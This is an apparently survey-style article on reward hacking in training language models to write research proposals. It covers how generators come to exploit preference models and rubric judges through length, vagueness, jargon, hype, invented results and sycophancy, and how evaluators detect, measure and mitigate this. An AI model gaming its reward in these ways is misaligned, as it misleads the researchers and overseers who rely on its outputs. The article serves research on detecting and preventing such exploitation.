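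But the rewriting model also tightened the sentences without being asked. If the tightening adds 0.3 to the score, the labels add only 0.2, which corresponds to a win rate of 55%. This error can reverse the result. If the evaluator had started with labelled proposals and had the model remove the labels, the originals would have scored 1.2 and the tightened plain versions 1.3, so the labels would have appeared to lower the score.

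### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, reduce this error by rewriting each text twice. The language model adds the labels, then removes them from its own rewrite:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original, plain | 1.0 |
| Rewritten with labels | 1.5 |
| Rewritten again without labels | 1.3 |

The evaluator compares only the two rewrites. Both have tightened sentences, so the effect of tightening cancels and the difference is 0.2, the correct value.

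Reber and colleagues tested the method on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which shouldn't change the score. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A single rewrite would therefore suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the review to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

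The proof that the errors cancel on average assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward adds to that of the feature. Labels could easily violate the first assumption, because adding them tends to lengthen a text and removing them tends to shorten it. If the extra words added 0.05 to the reward, rewriting twice would give an estimate of 0.25 instead of 0.2. The evaluator therefore still needs to control for length.

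The evaluator should also report how much the differences vary. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the average of 0.2 over 100 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.3. In a tournament, the share of pairs that the labelled version wins also matters. If the differences are normally distributed, that share would be about 66%.

### Where preference models and people disagree

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this method to compare preference models with people. For each of five features, they made 100 pairs of chatbot answers, exaggerating the feature in one answer of each pair. Three people judged each pair, as did four open preference models and three larger prompted models.

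| Exaggerated feature | Preference models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | about as often |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

On average, the preference models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was 12.6% for structure and over 50% for jargon and vagueness. The prompted models chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

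To predict what a generator will learn, an evaluator has to compare these figures with 50% as well as with people's choices. Training against these preference models would push a generator towards longer and vaguer answers. It probably wouldn't add jargon, since the models chose the jargon-heavy version slightly less than half the time, but it also wouldn't discourage jargon, which people clearly disliked.

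The human votes are a noisy standard. The published agreement rate implies that all three voters agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs that had a majority, so even a very good preference model would contradict some of the majorities. The three voters on vagueness were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing. A vaguer answer also contains fewer specifics, so vagueness isn't purely a surface feature. The results for structure need some caution too, because the paper prints the instruction for removing flattery in place of the one for removing structure, though this may only be a printing error.

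The same kind of pairs can help correct a preference model. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on examples in which the exaggerated version was always marked as the worse one. The average gap between how often the models and people chose that version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but their disagreement on individual pairs fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### From one feature to a share of the reward

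To estimate a feature's share of the reward gain, the evaluator can multiply its effect on the score by how much training changed the feature, then divide by the total gain. Suppose training raises the average score by 0.5 and the share of proposals with fashionable labels from 20% to 70%. If a label raises a proposal's score by 0.2, the 50-percentage-point increase contributed 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or a fifth of the gain.

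Adding up such shares for many features can count the same gain twice, since longer proposals also tend to have more citations, and it misses any feature that nobody listed. The evaluator can estimate the total with neutral rewriting, in which another model restates proposals from the starting generator and the trained one in the same plain wording. If the gain shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3, about 40% of it came from wording, and labels explain half of that. This estimate is too high if the restatement also drops useful detail from the trained generator's proposals.

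### Watching the features during training

Because the generator's texts and how the preference model scores them can change during training, the evaluator should repeat the measurements at regular checkpoints. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a suitable schedule. Every 20 steps, the generator answers a fixed set of prompts unlike its training prompts. The training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the answers. The researchers track the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, and the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. They also track the training reward, to check that a remedy hasn't merely slowed training.

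For a proposal generator, the evaluator would add a curve for each surface feature. If the reward comes from a tournament between proposals, the average reward is always one half, so its curve can't show improvement. The evaluator can instead have the training judge compare each checkpoint's proposals with a stored set from the starting generator, and plot the share that the new proposals win.

| Reward | Held-out judge's score | Feature | Likely explanation |
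|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Flat | Better research, or a style that both judges like and nobody is measuring |
| Rises | Flat or falling | Rises | Training is exploiting this feature |
| Rises | Flat or falling | Flat | Training is exploiting something else |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Better research, or a bias that both judges share |

Goel and colleagues compared two judges this way and found the divergence at about step 120. A sudden drop in every feature is also worth checking because it could mean another placeholder. In every case, someone should read the proposals that win most often.

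The evaluator can test the monitoring itself by planting a bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a judge a known bias so they can locate where exploitation begins. A developer could secretly add a small bonus for the word "agentic" in a trial run and record how many steps pass before its effect shows in the curves.

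### A careless judge or an incomplete rubric

The held-out judge's scores can diverge from the training reward because the training judge applies the criteria badly or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026, presented at ICML). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, using rubric scores from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) as the reward. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers, but its grades were not used as rewards.

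To detect careless judging, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

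Over a third of the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the answer satisfied only some of them. In about another third, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not state. This second error resembles the one that rewarded placeholders in the study by Salimi and colleagues.

To find out what the rubrics left out, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics help explain this, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on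 claims being true or on leaving things out.

The size of that reversal depends partly on the instructions. The prompt for judging without a rubric asked for a conciseness score and instructed the judge to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. A more neutral prompt might have favoured the untrained model less. No human compared the answers. On a separate set of answers graded by experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. These caveats do less to explain the large rise with the weak judge.

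Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. This probability stopped improving within 100 steps of the panel's peak score in all four main runs. A preference model trained on citations has no rubric to put in the prompt, so a developer would need some other description of a good proposal.

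### Why agreement among judges proves little

If three judges each make errors on 8% of pairs, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on about one pair in 2,000. But language models learn from similar texts and go through similar training, so they often make the same mistakes. If n judges have errors with an average correlation ρ, they provide about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

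independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 judges. Each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority answer from 100 people 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges.

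Choosing judges from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, however, errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate. A mixed panel of eleven models therefore made more independent errors than the panel of three but was slightly less accurate (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

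These correlations come from ordinary texts. A trained generator tends to produce texts that its own judge overrates, so a style bias shared with the held-out judges could matter more than they indicate. The evaluator can check for this by giving the held-out judges the same counterfactual pairs. If they also favour the labelled versions, their approval of a generator that uses more labels is weak evidence of better research. When three judges compare 200 pairs of proposals, the evaluator should also count 200 observations, not 600. In tests with ten judges and 100 pairs, Hossain and colleagues found that counting every vote separately could produce falsely significant results up to 28% of the time.

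Evaluators can use human judgments as a separate check. Gu and colleagues found that preference models trained on language models' ratings often fail to predict researchers' choices.

### How well do model judges match experts?

The largest comparison of research ideas is *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It collected over 6,000 judgments from 105 computer science researchers, who compared pairs of proposals from 14 language models and 5 research agents without knowing which system had written each one. Both proposals in a pair drew on the same list of earlier papers.

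Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of 14 model judges, matched the experts on overall quality 72.6% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50.6% for random guessing. Its score on feasibility was 64.6%, and only two other judges exceeded 60%. A panel of models is therefore a particularly poor check on whether a generator has started to propose too much work.

Chen and colleagues conclude that model judges can't reliably reproduce expert preferences, but the model's score of 72.6% could be close to the highest possible, because two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 56.8% of the time on overall quality. The two rates may be calculated slightly differently, so they don't show that the model is better than a second expert. The experts' reliability is also unclear, because the paper reports a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.61, which would normally go with a much higher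 rate than 56.8%.

Experts have stylistic preferences too. When two systems were about equally strong, the experts chose the longer proposal 55.8% of the time, and the model judges 58.9%. The longer proposals may have contained more useful detail. Highly ranked proposals often included equations and detailed algorithms, while low-ranked ones tended to be short and generic. The experts also judged novelty without looking anything up, so a confident claim could have influenced them.

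### A blinded expert audit

An expert audit should therefore control for style as well as hide which generator wrote each proposal. The evaluator randomly selects seed papers that were never used in training and, for each one, takes one proposal from the starting generator and one from the trained generator. Choosing only the highest-scoring proposals would show the generator's best work as judged by a score whose reliability is in doubt. A third set of proposals, from the checkpoint where the reward and the held-out judge diverged, would show whether later training made the proposals worse.

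The evaluator removes system names and distinctive formatting from each pair of proposals, randomises their order, and gives them to an expert in the field. The experts may search the literature but may not use language models. They first write down what each project would involve and cost, then choose the proposal they would rather spend their own time on, with ties allowed. They rate novelty and feasibility separately. At the end, they guess which proposal came from the trained generator. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

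Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of choices needed, not counting ties, is

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194

About 11% of the overall judgments in *Ideation Arena* were ties, so the audit needs about 220 pairs to allow for a similar share. Choices by the same expert also tend to be correlated. If each expert judges 11 pairs and that correlation is 0.05, the audit needs 1 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5 times as many pairs, or about 330 pairs and 30 experts.

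Adding pairs is more efficient than having several experts judge each one. If three experts each have an independent 60% chance of choosing the better proposal, their majority chooses it 64.8% of the time. The audit would then need about 88 pairs without ties, which takes 264 judgments instead of the 194 needed with one expert per pair. Two experts should still judge a few dozen of the pairs, so that the evaluator can measure how often they agree.

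This audit shows whether experts prefer the trained generator's proposals, but not how much of the preference comes from style. The evaluator can measure this by showing experts a random half of the pairs in their original wording and the other half rewritten in neutral wording. If the trained generator wins 60% of choices in the original wording and 50% in the neutral wording, style explains its whole advantage. Detecting that difference with the same reliability takes about 388 choices for each wording, or about 870 pairs in total with ties included. This assumes that each expert judges the same number of pairs in each wording, so that differences in taste between experts mostly cancel out.

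## Which changes to the reward blunt these exploits?

A developer can change the text that the preference model reads, subtract penalties from its score, correct the model, or limit how strongly training optimizes for its score. Gu and colleagues did the first two in TIGER, their system for fitting research ideas to one researcher's preferences. They then removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed, which is probably the most direct published test of such changes on a proposal generator.

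### Scoring a plain version of each idea

TIGER's generator writes eight ideas for each research request. A second language model rewrites each idea in plain, restrained wording, and the preference model scores only the rewrite. Another model, the quality judge, reads the original idea with a literature review and rates it from 0 to 4 on five criteria. The reward is

R = s_taste − p_faith − p_nov − p_feas − p_sig − p_coh − p_fmt − p_len

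Here s_taste is the preference model's score. The next five terms penalise an idea for misrepresenting the literature or inventing results, repeating earlier work, being infeasible, mattering little, and lacking coherence. Each of these penalties falls from 1 to 0 as the judge's rating rises from 0 to 4. An answer in the wrong format loses 2 points, and the length penalty rises from 0 at 2,000 characters to 2 at 4,000.

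A novelty claim that the rewriter removes can't raise the taste score, and it lowers the reward only if the quality judge penalizes it. Rewriting should therefore stop such claims from becoming more common, but won't necessarily make them rarer.

Wording can still affect the reward because the quality judge reads the original text. A boast that raised the novelty rating by one point would add 0.25 to the reward. The judge's instructions forbid credit for length, jargon or asserted novelty, but Gu and colleagues did not test whether the judge follows them. The judge needs the original to check faithfulness, because rewriting could delete the overstatements it should catch. A developer could give the judge the rewritten text for the other four ratings.

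The main drawback is the computing time. Each update uses 384 ideas, and each idea needs a rewrite, a taste score and a quality rating. The models that produce these have 27 billion parameters, while the generator has 8 billion.

### How much each part contributed

Gu and colleagues trained three more generators, each without one part of the reward. GPT-5.6 Terra, the language model whose ratings had trained the preference model, then compared each generator with the full system on 76 new requests.

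| Part left out | Comparisons won by the full system | Standard deviations above an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Quality judge (five penalties) | 69 of 76 | 7.1 |
| Preference model | 51 of 76 | 3.0 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 | 1.6 |

If each of the 76 comparisons were a fair coin toss, the full system would win 38 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.36. Its 45 wins are about 1.6 standard deviations above that, and chance alone would produce a result at least that far from 38, in either direction, about one time in seven. The experiment doesn't establish whether rewriting helped, because the full system's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 70%.

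The set-up may also have hidden some of the benefit. Every generator's prompt already asked for plain language without promotional framing. Terra also read neutral rewrites of the final ideas, so any extra hype in the version trained without rewriting had probably disappeared before the comparison. The 45 wins therefore mostly reflect whether rewriting during training improved the content. Testing its effect on hype would require a count of promotional words in the generators' original outputs, which Gu and colleagues do not report.

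The same language model judged all three comparisons, and the system was built to satisfy that model's preferences. The two PhD researchers judged only the full systems trained on their own ratings, comparing them with the much older GPT-4.1. They preferred TIGER's idea in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 pairs, and neither result clearly differs from chance.

Terra's verdicts may be a poor guide to what researchers would prefer. A preference model trained on the ratings of another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ordered the two researchers' pairs correctly 54.4% and 45.8% of the time, about as well as guessing. Models trained on each researcher's own ratings were correct 76.6% and 80.0% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the inputs, because the Haiku-trained model was also given the literature review, while the other two were given only the request and the idea. If a preference model has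 learned preferences other than the researchers', rewording the ideas won't correct it.

### What rewriting leaves in place

TIGER's rewriter has instructions to remove promotional framing, unsupported certainty and claims such as "first" or "revolutionary", unless they are necessary facts. This should remove most confident novelty claims. It should also remove many fashionable terms, because a plain description of a study without agents wouldn't need the word "agentic".

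The rewriter's instructions don't cover equations, references or extra aims, and they require it to leave the scientific content unchanged. It would therefore probably keep a decorative equation, a reference to a sixth paper reporting the same figures, or an unnecessary second hospital.

If training rewarded naming earlier work for its own sake, this rewriter would not prevent it. Gu and colleagues printed one pair of full descriptions, both written for the same request. The untrained generator's idea named no earlier work, while the trained generator's idea named ten systems, benchmarks and methods in four sentences. The prompt asked for comparisons grounded in the literature, so the names may well be useful, and a single example can't show a trend.

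A developer could instruct the rewriter to put equations into words unless a later step uses them, and to drop references that no claim depends on. This would extend rewriting to formalism and citation density, but the rewriter would then have to judge content as well as tone. If it misjudged the tumour proposal, it might delete the pilot study that justifies the sample sizes. Rewriting can't remove extra aims without changing the research.

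### Does plain wording lose information?

Neutral rewriting can remove content along with style, because clear writing and well-chosen formalism carry information. If the rewriter reduced the tumour study's sampling rule to general advice, the plan would look no better than one based on a guess. A generator trained on such rewrites would get no extra reward for working out the rule.

Clarity raises a different problem, because a rewriter that makes a muddled idea as clear as a well-written one gives the generator credit for the rewriter's work. The rewriter might even supply a missing step, much as Salimi and colleagues' grader filled in placeholders with its own ideas. The generator could then learn to write vaguely and let the rewriter find the best interpretation. Gu and colleagues forbid their rewriter to add contributions or evidence, but leave checking whether the content survives to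 future work.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) met a related difficulty when they trained preference models on paraphrases marked as equally good. They warn that a paraphrase meant to change only an answer's style may also change its substance. Training on paraphrases still helped, but other methods did better on both of the paper's main benchmarks.

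The objection justifies checking the rewrites, but not returning to scoring only the original wording. A rewrite can keep the sampling rule word for word, and the content check used for counterfactual pairs can catch rewrites that lose it. When a proposal's main contribution is mathematical, the rewriter should leave the equations unchanged.

Clarity can be scored separately, as pass or fail. A proposal would lose a fixed amount of reward if another model could not recover the plan from the original text. Once all eight proposals in a group pass, clarity no longer affects their ranking, so further polish earns no extra reward.

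### Penalties and length caps

Penalties can reduce some of the exploits that remain after rewriting, but only if the judge's instructions cover them. TIGER's faithfulness penalty applies to unsupported claims that no earlier study has tested something, and its novelty penalty applies to old methods under new names. The instructions cover scope less well. The judge is told not to mark an idea down for ambition or expense alone, although an "overly diffuse scope" lowers the coherence rating. No penalty targets unnecessary equations or redundant references.

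A length cap takes the least compute of these changes, since a program can apply it without calling another model. It limits the room for additions, which should restrain long reference lists and extra aims. It does much less to limit short additions, such as the word "agentic" or a phrase that adds two more model designs. A tight cap could favour an equation over the longer sentence that explains it. It can also leave no room for details that a reader needs, such as how the doctors will measure the tumours.

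### Training the preference model on matched pairs

A preference model that doesn't reward style would make rewriting less necessary. Srivastava and colleagues developed a training method for this purpose, called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that should matter in an answer, such as accuracy. It then rewrites answers to improve or damage one quality at a time, and the preference model learns to prefer the better version.

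The preference model also trains on pairs in which neither answer should win. To make them, Srivastava and colleagues match two answers with an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, however polished it is, so the correct verdict is a tie. With Δ for the difference between the two scores, the loss for such a pair is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ))

This is smallest when Δ = 0, so training pushes the scores together.

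A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of preference models, compared with 81.2% after ordinary training and 82.5% with an earlier debiasing method. The gains over the earlier method were largest in safety and reasoning. Crome did worse in some chat categories, by up to 3.3 percentage points. The main experiments used the preference models only to pick the best of up to 32 answers, which is a mild test. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, reinforcement learning exploited a formatting bias that this kind of selection did not.

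TIGER's preference model takes a research request as input, so a developer could use unrelated questions with it, for example by pairing two tumour proposals with a request about ocean currents. Scientific Judge, the citation-trained model of Tong and colleagues, takes only two papers and their dates, so there is no question to replace. It would instead need pairs that are labelled as ties and differ in one surface feature, such as formalism, redundant references, fashionable labels or novelty claims. To address scope, the developer could label a plan that exceeds its budget as worse than one that stays within it. A second model would have to write the pairs, and someone would have to check that each pair differs only as intended.

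However, reducing a bias may not be enough. In the earlier example, citations accounted for 80% of the variance in the reward, and research quality accounted for the rest. Halving the bias still leaves citations with 50%, and a tenfold reduction brings them down to about 4%.

### Editing the preference model directly

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) removes biases without retraining. It works on preference models that turn a text into a list of numbers h and score it with a weighted sum, w · h. The weights w are called the reward head.

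The method needs matched pairs of a sound answer and a "hacked" one that has a specific fault. Liu and colleagues take the pairs in which the preference model wrongly favours the hacked answer and average the difference in h between the two answers. This gives a direction v for each fault. They then subtract from w the part that lies along these directions:

w_new = w − αPw

P projects onto the space that the directions span, and α sets the strength of the edit. Along any direction v in that space, the new score changes by

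w_new · v = (1 − α)(w · v)

At α = 1 the fault has no effect on the model's score, and above 1 it lowers the score. Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.10 and 2.50 for their eight preference models, so every edited model penalises the patterns it used to reward. If the direction for padded references overlaps with the direction for useful ones, this penalty might teach a generator to cite too little.

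Their benchmark has 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 faults. Several are close to the faults in proposals, including made-up sources, real citations that don't support the claims, padding with legal jargon, and removal of appropriate hedges. One 3-billion-parameter model preferred the properly hedged answer only 21% of the time.

For each model, Liu and colleagues edited out the three or four faults it handled worst. According to their results table, on those faults the average share of pairs in which the models preferred the sound answer rose from 62% to 86%. That is a gain of 24 percentage points, although they report 21.1 in the text. Fine-tuning on the same examples raised the share much less.

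The text also says that every model improved on the faults left out of the edit, but the table shows small declines for three of the eight. Average accuracy fell by about one point on fluent but wrong answers, which played no part in the edits. Removing known faults therefore doesn't give general protection against fluent mistakes.

The edit needs little data, since about 20 training pairs per fault were enough to find the directions. With suitable pairs it might work on all five features, though the evidence so far covers only faults like bad citations, jargon and missing hedges. It would suit TIGER's preference models, which have a reward head of this kind, but wouldn't work directly on Scientific Judge, which writes its verdict in words. Liu and colleagues did not train a generator against an edited model, so it is unclear how quickly training would expose other weaknesses.

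### Averaging several preference models

A generator that exploits one preference model may fail to impress another, so a developer can average the scores of several. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what averaging can and can't remove. Suppose each of J models gives a score equal to true quality plus an error c that all of them share and an independent error u of its own. The error in the average then has variance

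Var(c) + Var(u)/J

If both variances are 0.04, a single model has an error variance of 0.08. Five models bring it down to 0.048, but no number of models can bring it below 0.04.

Disagreement among the models depends only on u, so it doesn't reveal the shared error. If every model gives extra credit for the word "novel", they will all agree. Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer can't distinguish such a bias from real quality using the scores alone, so an outside measure, such as experts' judgments, is needed.

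Experiments show the same limit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained groups of five preference models for chat and summarisation. The groups were harder to exploit than single models, especially when each member was pretrained separately (pretraining is the expensive first stage, in which a language model learns from general text). But all five members overrated some of the same habits. Summaries became too long when the reward was for quality and too short when it was for factual accuracy, and the chatbots overused formulaic answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that training against several evaluators gave a smoother reward but ended in the same late collapse as training against one, with accuracy on mathematics problems falling while the reward kept rising.

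Averaging should therefore help with features that only some preference models reward. Made-up sources are a promising case because the eight models Liu and colleagues tested varied widely, preferring the sound answer to the one with made-up sources in 34% to 98% of pairs. Averaging should help less with confident wording, because all six reviewers in the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave lower scores to cautious versions of papers. For formalism, fashionable terms and scope, the effect depends on whether the models share the bias. A debate among graders, like the one Salimi and colleagues built, can catch one grader's careless verdict but can't correct a mistake they all make.

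### Separating the question from the criteria

A generator rewarded by a rubric may earn credit by repeating the question. If a research goal asks for a method that works at several hospitals and the rubric checks whether the plan covers several hospitals, a paraphrase of the goal meets that criterion. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by taking the question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experiments. A model drafts criteria from both, and the pipeline keeps the ten that matter most given the answer.

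Wang and colleagues found that a model could infer 3.7% of their criteria from the question alone, compared with 31.3% for the machine-learning rubrics of Goel and colleagues. However, the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both wrote the criteria and checked them for leakage, so it may have missed some leaks.

They also trained a small generator on their data and another on an existing set of science rubrics. A language model judged the first generator's plan best in 58.1% of comparisons, the second's in 28.2%, and the untrained model's in the rest. The two datasets differ in many ways, so the first generator's advantage may not be due to less leakage.

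This change should reduce the reward for restating a goal in grander terms, which is one part of ambitious scope. It doesn't stop a generator from adding experiments, and might encourage it to, because over a third of the new criteria concern experimental design. It also has no direct effect on equations, references, fashionable terms or novelty claims. It requires a pipeline that processes the full text of thousands of papers, and it doesn't help a preference model that works without criteria.

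### Holding training back

According to the shift formula, a stronger KL penalty slows improvements in the research as much as it slows the growth of the five features. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the penalty works best with a better preference model, which can reduce the changes due to style alone. A strong penalty also preserves faults that the generator starts with, such as inventing references.

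Early stopping has much the same effect as a stronger KL penalty, and it requires little beyond a held-out judge to decide when to stop. It works best against exploits that appear late, such as the invented results that Goel and colleagues avoided by using an early checkpoint. But the plans from that checkpoint were already less feasible than the untrained model's. To prevent that, the developer would have had to stop even earlier, using a judge that could detect the drop in feasibility, which is the quality model judges assess worst.

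## Would rewarding the results of experiments remove the problem?

Wording that changes a proposal's score would not change the experiment's result, if whoever runs the experiment follows the plan faithfully. For example, a fashionable title, a decorative equation or a claim to be first would not change the model's errors in the tumour study. Extra experiments do change the plan, but they would now take work because someone has to run them.

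A reward based on results would give a generator little reason to exaggerate its style, because style doesn't affect the experiment. For the same reason, it wouldn't remove habits the generator already has, such as inventing references. It would also reward a copied method as much as an original one, so the developer would still need a novelty check.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

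In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues tested whether scores for proposals hold up once somebody does the research. They recruited 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours on one idea for prompting language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written 24. The researchers chose their preferred topics and then received a random idea from those topics, without learning who or what had written it. They could change details such as datasets, but not the method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, scored the papers and code. Reviewers had already scored the same ideas as proposals for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*

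| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project | Model ideas: proposal | Model ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas ended up scoring lower than the human ones, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

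The proposal scores were also a poor guide to which ideas were best. Overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out had a correlation of −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. With so few ideas, the true correlations could still be moderate.

These results show that reviewers overrated the model's proposals, but they don't show that its wording misled them. The agent had not been trained against a preference model, and the earlier study had standardised the style of all the proposals. Reviewers of proposals often assumed that a method would work, so an idea that sounded plausible but failed when tested would lose points however it was written.

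Overpromising explains a small part of the drop. To save time and money, the researchers replaced proposed human evaluations with automatic ones in six of the model's ideas and none of the human ideas. One of the six had promised ratings by native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer of the proposal had called a potential "major contribution". When Si and colleagues left out these six ideas, the model's scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

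### Running the experiments during training

A developer can put the experiments inside the training loop. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, did this for two tasks. One was to train a small language model to a target accuracy as quickly as possible. The other was to improve the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. For each idea, a language model wrote the code, and a computing cluster ran it and returned the result.

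They first used the results to guide a search, without training the generator. In each round, the generator read earlier ideas and their results, then proposed variations or new ideas. Within ten rounds, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from the baseline's 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best solution from a graduate class (68.8%). Training time for the small language model fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the human record was 2.1 minutes.

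Reinforcement learning was less successful. Si and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with the measured result as the reward, and gave 0 to ideas whose code failed. The average reward rose on both problems, but the best idea in each batch got no better. The ideas also became much less varied. On the training-speed problem, the number of ideas that made one of two simple, standard changes rose from 51 of 128 in the first batch to 119 of 128 by the end.

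The size of the rewards helps explain this. On that problem, the reward was 1 divided by the loss, a measure of the small model's prediction error. The baseline's loss of 3.255 gives a reward of 0.307, and the best loss the search found, 3.141, gives 0.318. A generator could gain about 0.31 by proposing something that ran at all, but only another 0.01 by matching the search's best idea. Simple ideas failed less often, so training favoured them. Si and colleagues briefly tried penalising similar ideas but saw no clear benefit.

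The generator also worked on a single problem in each run, which may have encouraged repetition. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) used a wider range of problems in *Scientist World*. They turned 1,000 AI papers into runnable experiments and scored each new method by how much it improved on the one in the paper. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 1,000 earlier research attempts, then rewarded it using the results of 1,500 ideas that other models had already tested. Reusing old results meant training didn't have to wait for new experiments.

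To compare the stages of training, Lu and colleagues had the same coding model implement each stage's ideas for ten papers kept out of training. On a scale where 0 matches the paper's method and 100 is about what leading models achieve, the median score rose from 41 to 84 after imitation and to 106 after the reward stage. About two thirds of the gain came from imitation, and ten papers are too few to measure the reward's contribution precisely.

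### Learning from past results

A developer can avoid running experiments during training by using a judge that predicts their results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge built from published papers. Each example pairs two methods that the same paper compared, and the label is the method that did better on most of the benchmarks. Training on 6,000 such pairs, combined with a literature search, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 51.9% to 77% on 1,585 newer pairs.

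On 45 pairs about language processing, the judge got 29 right (64.4%) and the majority vote of five experts got 22 right (48.9%), a lead of only seven pairs. Wen and colleagues also tested the judge on 33 pairs of unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, and it got 21 right. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about one time in twelve.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the judge relied on superficial features. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference, as did the ideas' relative age, but the judge slightly favoured longer descriptions. A language model then suggested hundreds of other features. Across the 289 suitable for testing, the judge was right 81.3% of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% when it didn't. For advanced mathematics, the figures were 79.7% and 73.8%. The judge therefore favours some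 of these features, which may be partly justified if they go with better results.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, report similar accuracy from a much smaller model. They trained it on pairs of methods from public leaderboards, and it predicted the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. They also report that it was robust to paraphrasing and differences in length.

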